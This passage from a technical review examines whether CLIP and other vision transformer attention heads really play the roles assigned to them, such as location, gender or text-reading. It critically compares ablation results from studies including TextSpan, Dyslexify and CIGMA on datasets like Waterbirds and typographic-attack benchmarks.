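However, a label rarely applies to only one head. At least four of the 64 heads have lists of colours, and at least three have lists of places. Other lists are mixed. For example, the list for head 11 of layer 23 begins with the letters N and J and also includes "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin".

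Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no clear role and offer three possible reasons. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack the right sentences to describe it, or several heads may have a role only together. A better pool would fix the second problem, but if the third is common, no list of sentences for a single head can be right.

In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), Madasu, Lal and Howard tried to measure how many lists are coherent. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models and took the top five phrases for each head. They then used ChatGPT to name the concept the phrases had in common, and three language models to judge whether each phrase fitted it. All three models agreed that all five phrases fitted for 17% to 33% of the heads, depending on the CLIP model.

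Even these figures may be too high, because some of the labels are very broad. Among the ten fully consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, two are labelled "Visual", and others are labelled "Subjects", "Creative" and "Stylistic". The score measures whether a head's five phrases fit its label, and almost any phrase about a picture fits "Visual".

Different methods agree on some labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues, who studied the geometry of head outputs, also found heads in late layers that read letters. But agreement about what a head's output resembles does not show whether the model uses that output.

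### Testing the location label on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset of images of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of either water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the combinations of bird and background give four groups. A classifier that relies on the background does well on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and badly on the other two groups. In half of the 5,794 test images, the background doesn't match the bird. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

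Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked the heads that seemed to encode location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. If those heads do encode location, CLIP should then rely less on the background. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and reported the best of the five results.

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
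|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Best of five random trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

Ablating the location heads raised accuracy more than the random control did in all three models. The control used the best random trial rather than the average, which made it harder to beat. Still, ablating random heads raised accuracy by 10 points in ViT-L/14, and in ViT-B/16 it produced more than half of the gain seen with the location heads. The paper describes the control only as ten random heads, so it may not match the location heads in number or in layer. Random heads from earlier layers would have almost no direct effect, which would make the control too easy to beat.

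The separate groups are more revealing than the worst one. In ViT-L/14 the results were:

| | Intact | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The ablation improved accuracy on both mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and left accuracy on both matched groups about the same, as expected from the label. The difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds shrank from 47.1 points to 22.0 for landbirds and from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds. If the ablation had merely made the model more inclined to answer "landbird", accuracy would have improved for landbirds on water but fallen for waterbirds on land.

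About half of the background's influence therefore remained after the ablation. The heads labeled "location" supply much of the information about the background, but other components must supply the rest. The results were more mixed in the other two models. In ViT-H/14, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, so the ablation also removed background information that had helped the model classify these images.

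This is decent evidence for a role. The researchers chose the heads using phrases and ImageNet pictures, not by checking which ablations raised accuracy on Waterbirds, so the test could have failed. But the test has three gaps. It covered the location heads only as a group, so it doesn't establish a role for any individual head, and the researchers didn't test the colour, shape and counting labels this way. The control was random heads rather than heads with another clear label, so removing the colour heads might help just as much. The test also measured only direct effects, which Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation.

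### Repeating the test and trying other labels

The closest thing to an independent replication is in *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that proposes a different way to find harmful heads and uses TextSpan as a baseline. It also uses OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes. For the baseline, Yeo, Mao and colleagues judged from TextSpan's phrases which heads carry background information. Ablating those heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 49.7% to 62.3% in ViT-B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in ViT-L/14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% in ViT-H/14.

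The effect was in the same direction as in the original study for every model, but its size differed. The gain in ViT-L/14 was 17 points instead of 25, and ViT-H/14 started 13 points higher. Different prompts or a different choice of heads could explain these differences. Yeo and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which lists count as "background", and that the work grows with the number of heads.

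They also tested the method on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs with an "easy" part showing animals in their usual habitats and a "hard" part showing them in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. Each model had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ablation lowered accuracy on the hard part in all three models, from 54.8% to 52.6%, from 66.1% to 62.5%, and from 72.7% to 71.4%.

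This seems to contradict the Waterbirds result, because removing heads that carry misleading background should help. Yeo and colleagues also report that the accuracy gap between easy and hard pictures widened, but this adds no information beyond the drop in hard accuracy. For each model, the gap and the hard accuracy add up to the same number whichever method they applied, so they must have calculated every gap from the intact model's easy accuracy. Accuracy on the easy pictures may have fallen even more than on the hard ones, in which case the model did come to rely less on the background.

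The result shows that the heads labeled "location" also provide information that helps distinguish 1,000 classes. This could be information about the scene, which narrows down the options even in an unusual habitat, or something about the animal that the phrases don't describe. Tests on Waterbirds couldn't have revealed either, because the dataset has only two classes and its backgrounds were chosen to mislead.

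A further objection is that the label "background" may cover heads with different roles. Yeo and colleagues looked for heads that push the model towards the wrong bird in pictures where the bird and background don't match. They then asked the model to name the background instead of the bird, and looked for heads that help with that. In ViT-B/16, the strongest head differed between the two searches. Ablating the heads that help to name the background damaged that ability much more than ablating the heads behind the wrong answers did.

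They conclude that some heads represent the background while others represent its association with a kind of bird, and that TextSpan's phrases don't distinguish the two. The claim about two kinds of head seems less secure than the claim about the phrases. It rests partly on the finding that ablating the "association" heads did little harm when the model had to name bird and background together, but ablating any head that contributes little to that task would give the same result. The criticism of the phrases is fair, because "Tranquil boating on a lake" could describe either kind of head, and only an intervention with a different question can separate them.

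The same preprint tests a second label, gender, by measuring how much a model's accuracy for an occupation differs between computer-generated pictures of men and women, across 177 occupations. Ablating the heads linked to gender by their TextSpan phrases reduced the average difference over the ten worst occupations from 54.7 to 42.7 points in ViT-L/14. The difference also fell in the other two models.

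The ten worst occupations make a poor test, however. Yeo and colleagues picked them because the intact model did worst on them, so almost any disturbance will tend to reduce the differences. Their control suggests this too. When they applied their full method, which also strengthens some of the heads' outputs, to random heads, the difference in ViT-L/14 fell to 35.3 points, lower than with the gender heads. The average difference over all occupations is more reliable. Intervening on the labeled heads reduced it from 12.9 to 10.2 points, while applying the full method to random heads increased it to 14.6. So the gender label has some support, though the effect is small.

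Madasu and colleagues ran the most direct test of selectivity. They used Country-211, a set of photographs to be classified by the country where they were taken, so heads that carry location should matter a lot. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the consistent heads labeled "location" lowered accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads with unrelated labels, such as "animals", had little effect. Removing all ten consistent heads lowered accuracy to 10.7%, so the location heads seem to account for most of that drop.

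This complements the Waterbirds result. Removing location heads helps when location is a misleading cue and hurts when location is the correct answer, and general damage to the model is unlikely to explain both. Madasu and colleagues also removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero, so both total and direct effects support the location label.

The evidence for other labels was weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, removing object heads from a ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.0%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.0% and removing colour heads to 87.2%. Removing object heads did the most damage, as expected, but only by about one point more than removing the others. The starting accuracy is also puzzling, because elsewhere the paper gives 75.7% and 72.1% on CIFAR-10 for its two ViT-B/32 models.

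Madasu and colleagues also make the broader claim that heads with consistent phrases matter more than others. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, removing the consistent heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 51.7%, while removing the least consistent ones lowered it only to 65.4%. But the paper's percentages imply that the first group has ten heads and the second has four, which may explain part of the difference. In the ViT-B/16 trained on the public LAION data, removing the least consistent heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than removing the consistent ones (to 75.4%, compared with 78.9%), even though about half as many heads were removed.

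A better comparison removes the same number of randomly chosen heads, averaged over five draws. This did much less damage than removing the consistent heads. However, six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the last layer, where direct effects are large, and the paper doesn't describe matching the random heads by layer. Heads with consistent phrases may tend to be in late layers, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also measures only how important the heads are, not whether their labels are right.

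### Models without a text encoder

All of this depends on CLIP's text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to five models without a text encoder. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Swin and MaxViT are supervised models that restrict attention to parts of the image.

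The method first splits a model's final vector into contributions from its late heads and MLP blocks. It then learns a separate linear map $f_j$ for each contribution $c_j$, chosen so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the same picture. The training loss is

$$L=\mathbb E\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_j f_j(c_j),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_j\big\|f_j^{\top}f_j-I\big\|_F .$$

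The first term rewards agreement with CLIP. The second penalises maps that do more than rotate or reflect a vector. Without the second term, a map could shrink the direction in which a head varies most and stretch a minor one, and the description in CLIP's space would no longer fit the original head.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT to test whether mapping a component into CLIP's space preserves its description. DeiT has a weight vector for every ImageNet class, so TextSpan can use the class names as its pool and describe a component without a map. They compared the top ten classes found this way with the top ten found in CLIP's space. On average, only 18.5% matched exactly. With a single map for all components, 8% matched, and about 1% would match by chance.

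Exact matching is a strict standard. One component's original list included a wardrobe, a desk and a medicine cabinet, and its mapped list included a filing cabinet and a bathtub. Both lists suggest indoor furnishings, although the mapped list also included a red wolf. The labels apply only loosely to DeiT, and there is no comparable check on the phrases for the other models.

Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that labeling each component with one role is the wrong approach. Several components often encoded the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet, and a single component could encode several features. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded only weakly to any given feature, but combinations of them encoded it well. Such joint encoding is the third explanation Gandelsman and colleagues gave for the heads whose roles were unclear.

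They therefore scored each component on each feature, which ranks the components instead of labelling them. For "location", they took the text vectors for words such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measured how closely the component's output in those directions follows the output of the whole model. The scores agreed fairly well with a second measure, which was how well each component retrieves matching pictures. But both measures rely on CLIP's text vectors, so an error in the mapping would affect both.

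An ablation of whole layers also suggests that the four models trained on ImageNet spread information more widely than CLIP does. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced each layer's contribution with its average, one layer after another, starting from the last. Accuracy on ImageNet quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the four ImageNet models, it reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been replaced. The late heads that TextSpan describes may therefore be specific to models trained in certain ways. If so, a label for a late head would cover less of what an ImageNet classifier does.

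To test the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues also used Waterbirds, in a version rebuilt to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds. For each model, they ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds.

| Worst-group accuracy | Intact | Ten location components ablated |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
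| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every model, but the study reports no random control. This is a serious omission because the best random trial in Gandelsman and colleagues' ViT-L/14 gained 10 points, more than most of the gains outside CLIP, though the models and datasets differ too much for a strict comparison. DINOv2 had almost no room to improve.

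Ablating the ten components in DeiT raised accuracy by 8 points for waterbirds on land and by 10 for landbirds on water, and lowered it by about 1 point for each of the two groups whose backgrounds matched the birds. In CLIP, the matched groups lost 9 and 11 points, so the ablation removed a cue that had been helping as well as misleading the model. Both patterns are consistent with the components carrying information about the background. However, the components could include MLP blocks, and no one ablated the ten separately, so the test supports a location role for the group but not for any single head in it.

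## Heads that read text inside images

Printed text is easier to control in an experiment than background, because researchers can add a word to a picture and leave most of the picture unchanged. Every photograph has a background, so they can only swap it for another, which may also differ in colour, light and much else.

CLIP is very sensitive to words inside images. It recognised an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, as shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) confirmed the weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, but they studied individual neurons in a convolutional CLIP model, not heads in a vision transformer. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Multimodal neurons*, calls these tricks typographic attacks and notes that they require only pen and paper.

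A picture attacked with a written word has two possible answers, the object and the word, and researchers can count how often the model gives each. If certain heads supply information about the text, removing them should make the model name the object more often and the word less often. It should also make the model worse at reading, but leave its accuracy on pictures without text about the same. General damage to the network would be unlikely to have all of these effects. The test is imperfect because the written word also covers part of the picture.

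### Where text reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Dyslexify* to find text-reading heads in five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

To find where the text enters the class token, linear probes were trained at every layer. These are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vector as input while the model stays fixed. At each layer, one probe predicted the object from the class token's vector and another predicted the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the layers, while word accuracy stayed low at first, climbed steeply in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% in all five models.

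Hufe and colleagues also compared the vector before and after each block. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, which makes sense because only attention can bring information from the patches to the class token. MLP blocks tended to lower the accuracy, and the researchers suggest that these blocks compress or discard information. In ViT-B, the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation between images also tended to fall after the MLP blocks in the middle layers, though it rose after those in layers 9 and 11.

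"Obscure" seems a safer word than "discard". A linear probe can't distinguish information that is gone from information in a form it can't decode, and the near-perfect accuracy at the end means that little about the word can have been permanently lost. The probes also don't show which heads bring in the word or whether the model's answer depends on it.

### How Dyslexify chooses and removes heads

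To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added text at the bottom centre of each. They then measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches goes to the text:

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{text}}\alpha_i(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(x)} .$$

The outer sum runs over the images $x$, and the class token's attention to itself doesn't count. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. Head 5 of layer 6 scored highest. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers with these high-scoring heads.

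This score is an attention map reduced to one number, so it has the same limits as any attention map. Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would also score well. Hufe and colleagues therefore used the score only to decide the order in which to test heads. Their method, Dyslexify, builds a set as follows:

1. Take the next head in the ranking and remove it together with the heads already chosen.
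2. If accuracy on attacked images doesn't rise, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
3. If accuracy on ordinary images is now a full percentage point or more below the intact model's, stop without adding the head.
4. Otherwise, add the head to the set and go on to the next.

Removing a head here means setting to zero what it adds at the class token. Its output at the patches stays the same, so the text remains available there, and a later head can still bring it to the class token. Later layers react to the changed class token, so the measured change includes more than the direct effect.

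### Gains, costs and controls

Hufe and colleagues also tried a defence that does not change the model. A text detector finds the writing in each picture, and a filter blurs it. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which each model named the right object.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked, intact model | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Ordinary, intact model | Ordinary, heads removed |
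|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Removing the heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 17 to 22 points and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary images. Blurring the word roughly shows how much accuracy can be recovered, since it removes the word but leaves part of the picture covered. Removing the heads recovered about two thirds of that amount in ViT-g and 82% to 92% in the other models.

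The paper reports that the removed heads make up 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's total, but its totals seem to be wrong. They correspond to 12 heads per layer in every model, but the four larger models have 16 per layer. Either Hufe and colleagues miscounted, or their search missed a quarter of the heads in those models.

The selection rule also guarantees part of the result, because it keeps only heads whose removal helps on attacked ImageNet-100 images and stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one point. Other datasets are therefore a fairer test. On three datasets of sticky-note attacks, removing the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. On ordinary pictures of food and aircraft, accuracy mostly changed by no more than one point, but ViT-L lost 1.2 points on food and 1.7 on aircraft. The method also worked in a ViT-L adapted to diagnose skin lesions, once the search for heads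 was repeated on that model. Added text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

Blurring also serves as a control. If removing the heads helped for a reason unrelated to text, it should still help after the text is gone. But it didn't help on blurred images, where removing the heads changed accuracy by between -1.1 and +0.02 points.

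In another test, Hufe and colleagues changed how much the chosen heads take from the patches. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\tau$ and rescaled the rest, so that each head added

$$o_h(\tau)=\tau\,W_hz_0+(1-\tau)\,\frac{\sum_{i\ge1}\alpha_iW_hz_i}{\sum_{i\ge1}\alpha_i}.$$

Raising $\tau$ weakened the attack, and lowering $\tau$ strengthened it. General damage to the model could explain a weaker attack but would not easily explain a stronger one.

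The heads seem to make a similar adjustment without any intervention. In ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6 gives the patches more attention when a picture contains text. Ordinary ImageNet-100 images fell into two groups by how much attention this head gave the patches, and Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in the group with more. This is good evidence that the head responds to text, because the researchers hadn't added that text themselves.

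What the paper lacks is a control with randomly chosen heads.

### Finding text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labeled images because its selection rule checks accuracy at every step. The method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* instead examines what each head's output contains. For every late layer, it trains a sparse dictionary that rewrites each head's output as a long list of features, most of them zero on any given image. Each feature belongs to one head and corresponds to a direction $u$ in that head's output. It then scores the features in two ways.

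The Clarity Score uses the $n$ images that activate a feature most strongly. It is the average similarity between their CLIP vectors:

$$\mathrm{CS}(u)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(M(I_i),M(I_j)\big).$$

A feature for Siamese cats gets a high score because its images all look alike. A feature for a piece of text gets a low score because the same lettering can appear on a camera lens, a poster or a shop sign. Heads whose features score low on average are therefore likely to be lexical (responding to writing), while heads whose features score high are likely to be semantic (responding to objects).

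The second score requires pictures with text in a known place. The method shrinks each picture slightly and prints a word in the freed strip, so the word covers nothing. Let $g_i$ be how strongly position $i$ carries the feature, and let $b=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$ be the feature's total strength in the head's output. If $e_i$ is the attention score of position $i$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial e_i}=\alpha_i\,(g_i-b).$$

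This value is positive only if the position carries more of the feature than the head's weighted average. The method sets negative values to zero, averages the rest separately inside and outside the text, and divides the inside average by the sum of the two averages, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a head gives a text patch a weight of 0.9 and another patch a weight of 0.1, but the text patch carries none of the feature and the other carries 5 units. Then $b$ is 0.5, and the derivative is −0.45 for the text patch and 0.45 for the other. Dyslexify's attention score for this picture would be 0.9, but the new text score would be 0.

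A head counts as lexical if its Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer, or if its text score is far enough above the average. Heads in between are left unclassified. Only the Clarity Score is entirely label-free, because setting the text score's threshold requires a small set of attacked images. The two scores mostly agree in the late layers, even though the Clarity Score is computed without added text.

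### Whether the two methods agree

The label-free method turns off its chosen heads by setting $\tau$ to 1, so they receive no information from the patches. The table gives object accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models. RTA-100 is one of the sticky-note collections. For Text-D, an image editor added words as neon signs, billboards and similar objects.

| | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Text-D |
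|---|---|---|---|
| Intact models | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify, repeated for the comparison | 81.3 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, original results | 81.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 76.7 |

The label-free method scores a few points higher than Dyslexify, but this lead isn't very secure. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, an earlier paper from the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), also repeated Dyslexify and reports 67.0% for ViT-g on RTA-100, where the later paper reports 59.9%. Which method leads also depends on the model, with Dyslexify doing better in ViT-L and clearly worse in ViT-H. The later paper also compares the methods on the two smaller sticky-note collections, but its percentages imply that it tested them on different numbers of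 images. Overall, the label-free method seems to match Dyslexify.

The two methods can't be finding exactly the same heads, because the label-free search covers only the last fifth of the layers. In ViT-B, that excludes head 5 of layer 6, which Dyslexify ranks first. The paper doesn't report how many heads the two sets share. If the overlap is small, text must reach the class token through several places, and blocking some of them is enough for most of the gain. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which intervenes on connections between components, found that interventions in early layers also make attacks less successful.

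The label-free paper also provides the missing random control. For each model, it draws 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the set the Clarity Score selected, and silences them in the same way. The table shows the change in object accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Attacked: chosen heads | Attacked: random average | Attacked: best random set | Ordinary: chosen heads | Ordinary: random average |
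|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

In every model, silencing the chosen heads helped more than silencing even the best random set, though only barely in ViT-bigG. Some random sets helped a lot, perhaps because they included some of the text heads. On ordinary images, silencing random late heads lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average, so recognising objects depends unusually little on the text heads.

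A head can also seem to respond to writing and have no such effect. The label-free paper applies its method to the image encoders of systems that answer questions about pictures. In one of them, InternVL3.5-8B, it found a feature that responded to typewriter keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal, a clear example of a response to writing. Silencing the selected heads changed the number of correct answers on attacked pictures by at most 3 out of 3,166. In another system, Qwen3-VL 8B, the same procedure corrected 67 more answers on the easiest set of attacked pictures.

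### Text only, or everything these heads supply

Both interventions remove more than text. Dyslexify deletes everything a chosen head adds at the class token, and setting $\tau$ to 1 deletes everything the head takes from the patches. If a head also passed on the colour of a logo, that information would be deleted too.

Hufe and colleagues tested reading by having the models match pictures of words to a short list of candidates. Removing the heads lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% in ViT-B, from 65.8% to 35.5% in ViT-L, and by 12 to 20 points in the three larger models. The same removals lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy by less than one point, so the heads are clearly selective for text. But the models don't depend entirely on these heads to read, since the three larger ones could still read just over half of the words without them.

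The heads also seem to supply something useful when no text is present. The label-free paper tests a version that silences a chosen head only when its output is larger than it usually is on pictures without text. In ViT-bigG, this reduced the accuracy loss on ordinary images from 3.3 points to 0.4, but it also reduced the gain on RTA-100 from 13.8 points to 9.6. For the other models, the loss on ordinary images was already small, but that doesn't prove that a head supplies only text. Other heads may duplicate the rest of what it supplies, or telling the 100 classes apart may not require it.

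Activation patching could settle whether silencing the text heads raises accuracy only because it removes the word's influence. Replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on the same picture without the word would remove that influence and keep whatever else the heads supply. If accuracy rose as much as it does when the heads are silenced, the word alone would explain the gain. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor the label-free paper ran this test, although typographic attacks provide the matched pictures with almost no extra work.

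"Text" may also be too narrow a label for what these heads respond to. When the label-free paper repeated its scoring with scrambled letter shapes instead of words, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order) and changed only moderately in ViT-H (0.79). So the score picks out heads that respond to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B, rankings made with a plain or blank strip at the edge predicted the effects of silencing single heads nearly as well as rankings made with real words, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders in general. In ViT-H, rankings made with strips without writing predicted these effects poorly.

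The heads do seem to pass on which word is present, however. In a test with 100 different words, 69% of the text features in the last layer of ViT-B were tied to a particular word, meaning that the same word appeared on at least five of the ten images that activated the feature most.

### One head or the whole set

Liu and colleagues varied the number of heads they silenced in ViT-H, which gives the best indication of how widely the effect is spread. Their method resembles the later text score but uses random directions instead of a trained dictionary. These are the results on RTA-100:

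| Heads silenced | Names the object | Names the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% |

The four highest-scoring heads account for more than half of the gain, about 3 points per head. The next eleven add less than 1 point each, and the last nine add nothing.

The label-free paper silences late heads one at a time, but only to check its rankings. The ranking by Clarity Score correlated with the ranking by the effect of silencing each head alone, at 0.71 in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H. Individual heads must therefore have measurable effects of their own, at least in ViT-B. The weaker correlation in ViT-H could mean that its heads overlap more, so that when one is silenced, others still supply the same word.

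Results on two attacked pictures suggest that different heads in ViT-B may pick up different words. On a picture of a boar with the word "cauliflower", head 7 of layer 10 drew on the word, but head 11 of layer 11 covered only part of it. On a picture of a melon with the word "pot", head 11 picked up the word and head 7 missed it. If this pattern holds on more pictures, "supplies text" describes the set of heads better than it describes either head alone.

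Dyslexify's selection rule can't isolate each head's contribution either. A head's measured gain depends on which heads the rule has already removed, and the rule never returns to a head it has skipped. So if two heads duplicate each other, the rule may skip both, even though removing them together might have helped.

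## Heads that respond to backgrounds and printed marks

Silencing CLIP's text heads changed its answers in a predictable way. Other studies looked for heads that carry cues a classifier shouldn't use, such as the scenery behind an animal, a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, or a person's gender when the task is to name their job. Their results range from gains of more than 20 points to no detectable effect. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers chose heads by their effect on the predictions, while others considered only where the heads attend.

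### Scoring heads by hiding the background

Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, a paper for the CVPR conference in 2026, score each head by how much it makes the prediction depend on the background. Their method needs no human labels for what the background is:

1. For each picture, learn a mask, a grid of 32 × 32 values that sets how much of each part stays visible. The picture's average colour fills in the rest. Over 250 steps, adjust the mask to keep the prediction the same while showing as little as possible. The 35% of pixels with the highest values become the "foreground".
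2. Make two edited pictures, one with the foreground hidden under the average colour and one with the background hidden.
3. Measure how far the model's prediction moves in each case.
4. Set one head's weights to zero, so that it adds nothing at any position, and measure again. Repeat this for every head.
5. Remove the 16 heads with the highest scores.

Write $q$ for the class probabilities on the original picture, and $q_{-\text{fg}}$ and $q_{-\text{bg}}$ for those with the foreground or the background hidden. The foreground information gain, the background information gain and the background influence ratio are

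$$\mathrm{FIG}=\mathrm{JS}(q,q_{-\text{fg}}),\qquad \mathrm{BIG}=\mathrm{JS}(q,q_{-\text{bg}}),\qquad \mathrm{BIR}=\frac{\mathrm{BIG}}{\mathrm{FIG}+\mathrm{BIG}} .$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Li and colleagues also used to measure the effect of removing a head. Maliha and Hougen use natural logarithms, so its maximum is about 0.69. A head's score is the average amount by which BIG falls when the head is gone:

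$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{BIG}_i-\mathrm{BIG}_i^{(-h)}\big).$$

Suppose a model gives a picture of a gull over water a probability of 0.9 for "gull" and 0.1 for "crow". These become 0.3 and 0.7 with the bird hidden, and 0.7 and 0.3 with the water hidden. FIG is then 0.205, BIG is 0.032, and BIR is 0.14, so the prediction depends mostly on the bird. Removing a head that supplies information about the water changes the probability of "gull" to 0.85 on the original picture and 0.80 with the water hidden. BIG drops from 0.032 to 0.002, so the head scores 0.030.

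But if removing a different head breaks the model, so that it answers 0.5 and 0.5 for every picture, hiding the water changes nothing. BIG is then zero, and this head gets the higher score of 0.032. Any removal that makes predictions less sensitive to the picture raises the score, even if FIG collapses too. A high score alone therefore can't establish that a head supplies information about the background.

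BIG measures how much the prediction depends on the less important 65% of the pixels. In many pictures these may well be the background, but the method doesn't guarantee it, because the mask keeps whichever pixels preserve the prediction, whether or not they show the object. If a model recognised gulls entirely by the water, the best mask would keep the water and hide the bird, and BIG would be close to zero even though the model relied on the background.

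### How much CIGMA's removals help

Across three vision-language models and three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet), *CIGMA* reports accuracy gains of 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and reductions in background reliance of 79.5% to 88.1%, without retraining. It also reports results for one of these models, InternVL2-26B, on two benchmarks with known misleading cues. MDP is a pruning method designed to make models faster.

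| | Intact | MDP | 16 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 87.4% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 68.9% | 71.1% | 86.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair), average accuracy | 90.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair), worst group | 62.4% | 64.6% | 84.7% |

Removing 16 random heads from the same layers would test whether the choice of heads matters. This control is especially important on Waterbirds, where ablating random heads also helped in Gandelsman and colleagues' tests. The comparison with MDP doesn't test the choice of heads, because MDP pursues a different goal.

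The CelebA result is also odd for a method that targets backgrounds. Few of the blond people in that dataset are men, so the misleading cue is gender, which is visible mainly in the face. The 22-point gain suggests that the removed heads carry information about something other than the background. Alternatively, the masks may have kept the hair and counted the face as background.

Two of the paper's own tests fit poorly with the main accuracy gains it reports. In one, Maliha and Hougen removed the selected heads one group of layers at a time. Averaged over all models and datasets, removing the early group lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, the middle group by 0.8 and the late group by 0.2. It is hard to see how removing all three groups together could raise accuracy by at least 7.6 points, unless the groups duplicate one another.

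The other discrepancy concerns Tiny-ImageNet. Papernotes' *CIGMA*, a third-party summary of the paper, lists an increase from 68.0% to 90.4% for InternVL2-26B in the main results. It also lists a test of how many heads to remove, in which accuracy rose from 79.6% with none removed to 82.1% with 16 and fell to 80.2% with 32. Maliha and Hougen ran that test on a random 80% of the data, which should give nearly the same accuracy as the whole. If both experiments used the same model and data, the pruned model would have to classify 124% of the remaining 20% of the pictures correctly, which is impossible. The experiments must therefore differ in some way besides the sampling, and it is unclear whether the gain is closer to 22 points or to 2.5.

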